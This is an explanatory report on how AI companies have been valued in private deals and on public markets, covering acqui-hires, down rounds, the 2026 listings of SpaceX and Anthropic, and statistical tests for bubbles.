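| Start-up | Last valuation | Deal | Reported fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | $4 billion (2023) | Microsoft, March 2024 | about $650 million |
| Adept | about $1 billion (2023) | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million |
| Character.AI | $1 billion (2023) | Google, August 2024 | about $2.7 billion |

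Inflection received a fee of about a sixth of its last valuation, yet its investors reportedly got 1.1 to 1.5 times their money back. The fee alone could not have paid for that, because Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion. Unspent cash or other arrangements probably covered the rest. Adept's investors roughly got their money back, which liquidation preferences make possible even when a company is worth far less than its headline valuation.

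Google's deal with Character.AI valued the company's shares at about $2.5 billion, two and a half times the valuation in its previous round, so the company was not avoiding a lower price. It gave up building its own large models because of the cost, and its investors made a good profit.

#### Rescue and closure

Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, had no such buyer. Investors valued it at $1 billion in October 2022, but it spent much more than it earned, and its founder resigned as chief executive in March 2024. That June, a new group of investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from some $300 million of future commitments. Creditors will accept such losses if they expect to recover even less in a bankruptcy. S&P Global said in 2026 that Stability AI appeared to be recovering.

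The largest AI developers would be much harder to rescue in this way. Anthropic's non-cancellable computing commitments alone are more than a thousand times what Stability AI's suppliers gave up.

Lenders can bring a company down quickly, as they did with Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development. It had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft. In 2025 it admitted that its 2024 revenue was about $55 million, a quarter of what it had told creditors. One lender seized $37 million from its accounts, and the company entered insolvency proceedings in May. It never had a down round, so its last recorded price was its highest.

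### Klarna's recovery after an 85% cut

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, accepted a lower price in 2022. Interest rates were rising, listed payment companies had lost much of their value, and Klarna was making large losses.

| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | raised $639 million | $45.6 billion |
| July 2022 | raised $800 million | $6.7 billion |
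| September 2025 | listed in New York at $40 a share | about $15 billion |

Klarna's headline valuation fell by 85% in thirteen months. Excluding the $800 million of new money, it fell by 87%, which is closer to the fall in the price of each share. The company cut its staff and its credit losses, kept growing, and made a small profit in 2024. At the listing price, investors who bought in 2022 had roughly doubled their money, while those who bought in 2021 had lost about two-thirds of theirs. The shares rose on the first day of trading but fell below $40 before the end of the year.

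Facebook recovered after its valuation fell. Microsoft bought shares at a valuation of $15 billion in 2007, and the Russian investment firm Digital Sky Technologies invested at a valuation of $10 billion in 2009. Facebook went public in 2012 at $104 billion.

Both companies are famous because they survived, so they provide little evidence about a company's odds after a down round. But they do contradict the claim that every round needs a larger story. Klarna raised $800 million from investors who expected much less of it than the previous year's investors had, so a company can raise money with a smaller story if it accepts a lower price.

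## How have public markets priced these companies?

Stock-market investors have so far paid more for Anthropic than private investors did in its last round. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, 41% above the price private investors paid in May, and closed at $121.04 on December 3. But its shares had traded for only eleven days by December 4, and their highest price in that time was two-thirds above their lowest. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June at a valuation 40% above February's, but by late November its shares had fallen below their offer price.

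### Why a listing tests a private price

A private round needs only a few willing buyers, but a listed company's share price depends on what buyers will pay each day, and they can read its audited accounts. Doubters can also bet against the shares. A short seller borrows a share and sells it for $100. If the price falls to $70, they can buy it back and gain $30 before fees, but if it rises to $150, they lose $50.

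This works poorly at first because few shares are available. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, about 6% of the total including staff options. Insiders usually can't sell for 180 days, and short sellers have few shares to borrow. Index funds, which copy a list of companies, must buy any share that joins the list, whatever its price.

### SpaceX

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, according to *SpaceX Share Price Crash Erases IPO Gains Within Days of Nasdaq Debut* (Holloway, 2026). The offer valued the company at $1.75 trillion. Excluding the money raised, the valuation was $1.675 trillion, or 1.34 times the $1.25 trillion set in the February merger with xAI.

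Musk led both companies in that merger, so the valuation it set is a weak benchmark. The last prices involving outside investors were about $800 billion for SpaceX, in a sale of existing shares in December 2025, and a reported $230 billion for xAI a month later. The offer price valued the merged company at more than 60% above the sum of those two figures.

The shares ended October at $134.72 and were trading at $127.44 on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The November price is 6% below the offer price and values the company at about $1.65 trillion, well above the private figures and Damodaran's estimate of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. SpaceX published its $28.5 trillion market estimate before trading began, so a change in the estimate can't explain the share price moves since then.

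### Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic's backers were modeling a valuation of at least $2 trillion, with some models reaching $3 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades* (Stanciuc, 2026). The report that Anthropic would claim a market above $30 trillion came out the same month. Expectations still fell, and in November the company proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share, which would value it at up to $1.4 trillion.

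A company can set a low price range as a tactic. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique said that asking for less than investors expect lets them bid the price up (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). Anthropic then sold 19% more shares than planned, at a price above the range.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price | Compared with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
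| May | last private round | $58.90 | −29% |
| November 10 | proposed range | $70 to $78 | −16% to −6% |
| November 18 | offer price | $83 | |
| November 19 | first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19 | close | about $97 | +17% |
| November 25 | lowest price | $73.85 | −11% |
| November 30 | close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 3 | close | $121.04 | +46% |
| December 4 | soon after opening | $114.44 | +38% |

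The first closing price comes from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), and the November 30 close comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The other trading prices up to December 3 come from the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). The lowest of these prices was still 25% above what private investors had paid in May.

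That doesn't prove the May price was right, because the business had changed. According to Dina, Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from above $47 billion in May to about $81 billion at the end of October, including a $10 billion increase in October. At the offer price, investors paid about 18.5 times that revenue, compared with at most 20.5 times in May. The share price had risen 41% and revenue about 72%, so buyers at the listing didn't have to value each dollar of revenue more highly than the private investors had. By December 3 the shares were trading at about 27 times the October run rate, or 24 times if November added another $10 billion.

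#### How much did Anthropic raise?

Press reports give several totals for the listing because they count different sales. All the shares sold at $83.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | 980 million shares in the original offering |
| $93.5 billion | the original offering and 147 million extra shares for the underwriters |
| $107.3 billion | the original offering and a $26 billion private sale |
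| $119.5 billion | all three |

The underwriters had an option to buy the extra shares at the offer price. Banks commonly sell such shares to clients at the start. They then use the option if the price rises, or buy replacements on the market if it falls, which supports the price. Anthropic's banks had used their option in full by November 20, so they had little reason to buy shares when the price fell below $83 the following week.

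According to Anthropic (2026), seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought 313 million shares in the private sale. Several of them supply Anthropic, so their purchases are weaker evidence of what the shares are worth. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the stock in the public offering. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees.

#### What was the whole company worth?

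Reports of Anthropic's total value are even harder to compare. Dividing each reported value by the share price shows why.

| | Share price | Reported value | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, November 18 | $83 | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | about $2 trillion | 17.9 billion |
| Close, November 19 | about $97 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 billion |
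| Early trading, December 3 | $118.86 | $1.57 trillion | 13.2 billion |

*Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) gives the value at the first trade, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the value at that day's close. The share price fell only 13% that day, although the two values suggest that the company lost a third of its value. The higher values include staff options and restricted shares, and the lower ones apparently leave them out.

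Private valuations normally include them, so the $965 billion valuation from May should be compared with the $1.5 trillion at the offer. With them included, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion at the close on December 3, more than the $2 trillion that investors had stopped expecting weeks earlier.

### Is a small supply of shares raising the price?

Investors traded about 2.3 billion Anthropic shares in the first ten days, roughly twice the number sold in the public offering. Analysts cited by 快科技 partly blame the price swings on the small number of shares available. Heavy trading, few shares and a high price also fit Scheinkman and Xiong's resale theory, in which buyers pay extra for the chance to sell to someone more optimistic. But famous new listings trade heavily anyway, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that buyers paid extra for that chance.

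A better test will come when insiders can sell their shares. If the usual 180-day limit applies, SpaceX's insiders can sell from around December 2026 and Anthropic's from mid-May 2027. If a share price falls then, even though everyone knew the date in advance, that would suggest that a scarcity of shares had been holding it up.

Index funds have probably mattered less. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, which funds with more than $800 billion track, on December 21. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will buy roughly $6 billion of its stock, and Faisal cites a lower estimate of $4.6 billion. 快科技's figures give an average price paid of about $96 since the listing, and trading of about $22 billion a day. The expected purchases are about a quarter of one day's trading, and other investors can buy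 before the funds do. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the same index, according to AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026).

### How listed prices react to news

On December 4, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, investors sold shares in AI-related companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Anthropic's shares reached a record $124.17 that morning but had fallen to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

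OpenAI isn't listed, so it had no daily share price. It was still trying to complete its funding round at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the drop in other companies' shares is only a rough guide to what investors would then have paid for OpenAI's. Nvidia fell nearly 8% that day, but it was also expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and its chief executive had just faced senators' questions about chips reaching China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

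### Other AI listings

Anthropic was the first leading American model developer to list. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had already listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CoreWeave listed in New York in March 2025.

| | Last private valuation | Valuation at the offer price | Offer price | First-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $23 billion | about $23 billion | $40 | $40 |
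| Zhipu | about $3.5 billion | about $6.6 billion | HK$116.20 | HK$131.50 |
| MiniMax | about $4.2 billion | about $6.5 billion | HK$165 | HK$345 |

Excluding the new money, Zhipu's offer price valued the company at about 1.7 times its last private valuation, and MiniMax's at about 1.4 times. MiniMax's share price then doubled on the first day, which suggests the banks had badly underestimated demand or that too few shares were available to meet it.

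CoreWeave's listing looked like a failure at first because the company priced its shares at $40, below the $47 to $55 it had hoped for, and sold fewer than planned. Less than three months later the price passed $180, but by the end of 2025 it had fallen to just over $70. An investor judging CoreWeave's private valuation by its share price would have called it fair on the first day, far too low in June and somewhat too low in December.

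These companies also chose when to list. Start-ups that expect a poor reception can wait, as OpenAI has done, so completed listings give too favorable a picture of private valuations in general. Even so, some companies, including Square and Klarna, have listed below an earlier private price.

### Do statistical tests find a bubble?

Economists usually call a price a bubble when it exceeds what the expected future cash can justify. Since nobody can observe that value directly, some researchers look for a pattern in prices instead. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, test for explosive growth, in which each rise makes the next one larger. In simplified form, they estimate:

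```
price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + effect of recent changes + random shock
```

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate, but if δ is above 1, the price tends to grow by a percentage of itself each day. A δ of 1.01, for example, would double the price in about 70 trading days. The researchers repeat the estimate with each new day's price. They date the start of a bubble to the day the test statistic rises above a threshold, provided it stays there for two months.

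An older version of the test assumes that the typical size of daily price swings never changes, so it can falsely detect explosive growth in a turbulent period. Sarkar and Wells use a version that allows the typical size to change. They applied both to twelve large companies linked to AI, using prices from 2022 to 2026.

| | Older test | Sarkar and Wells's test |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with explosive prices | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
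| Not flagged | Tesla | Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, ASML |

The newer test flagged six companies: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the chip manufacturer TSMC. It found a bubble in the broad Nasdaq index from April 1995 to September 2000, but none between 2020 and 2026. The results therefore point to bubbles in particular shares, mostly those of chip companies, rather than in the whole technology market.

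Even six may be too many. An ordinary wandering price would cross the threshold about a tenth of the time, so we should expect about one false alarm in twelve. The researchers also chose the companies by their market value in March 2026, which favors shares that had already risen a lot.

The test also can't show whether a rise was justified, because it doesn't compare prices with profits. Sarkar and Wells date a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, when the company's sales and profits were growing extremely fast. Two months after the bubble supposedly collapsed, the shares reached $147, higher than at any time during it.

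Wang and Chen propose comparing the price with an estimate of value, but the answer depends on the estimate. Anthropic's price of $2.2 trillion was about 50% above Damodaran's October valuation of $1.48 trillion. It was at least two and a half times PitchBook's central estimate, made when private investors valued the company at $965 billion.

None of these price tests can assess a private round. Sarkar and Wells calibrated theirs on series of 100 to 1,000 prices, while OpenAI had four headline valuations between October 2024 and March 2026. Anthropic will not have 100 daily prices until about mid-April 2027.

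### How much can a few weeks of trading show?

Little can be learned from Anthropic's share price over its first eleven days. As a rough calculation, if its volatility is 90% a year, the figure Gornall and Strebulaev used for highly valued start-ups, chance alone would typically move the price by about 19% in eleven days. An investor who wanted 15% a year would expect to earn only about 0.6% in that time, so random price movements could easily hide even a large overpayment.

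Anthropic's value, including options, rose from about $1.3 trillion at its lowest price on November 25 to $2.2 trillion at the close on December 3. On Peterson's most lenient assumptions, the revenue needed in ten years to support that value rose from about $540 billion to $900 billion. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough in eight days to justify such a change, so at least one of those prices was probably far too high or too low.

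Researchers get around this problem by averaging many listings over several years. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), the finance professor Jay Ritter followed 1,526 American companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. In the three years after the first day's close, their shares returned an average of 34%, compared with 62% for similar companies that were already listed. Investors in the new listings therefore had about 17% less money at the end. Companies that listed in the busiest years did worst, which Ritter took as a sign that investors are sometimes too optimistic about young, growing companies.

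Ritter's later figures, which begin in 1980, show an average first-day gain of about 19%, so Anthropic's 17% was ordinary. Over the three years after its first day, the average new listing trailed the market by a little under 20 percentage points, but companies with large sales did much better than those with small ones. *Myth or Reality? The Long-Run Underperformance of Initial Public Offerings* (Brav and Gompers, 1997) found that venture-backed companies did not underperform, and that small, highly priced companies did badly whether or not they had recently listed.

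Anthropic has venture backing and far larger sales than almost any company in these studies, so the usual reasons to expect poor returns apply less to it. But its size makes large gains harder. A small company can reward investors by growing to a size many others have reached, while Anthropic would have to be worth about $6.6 trillion to triple its December 3 value.
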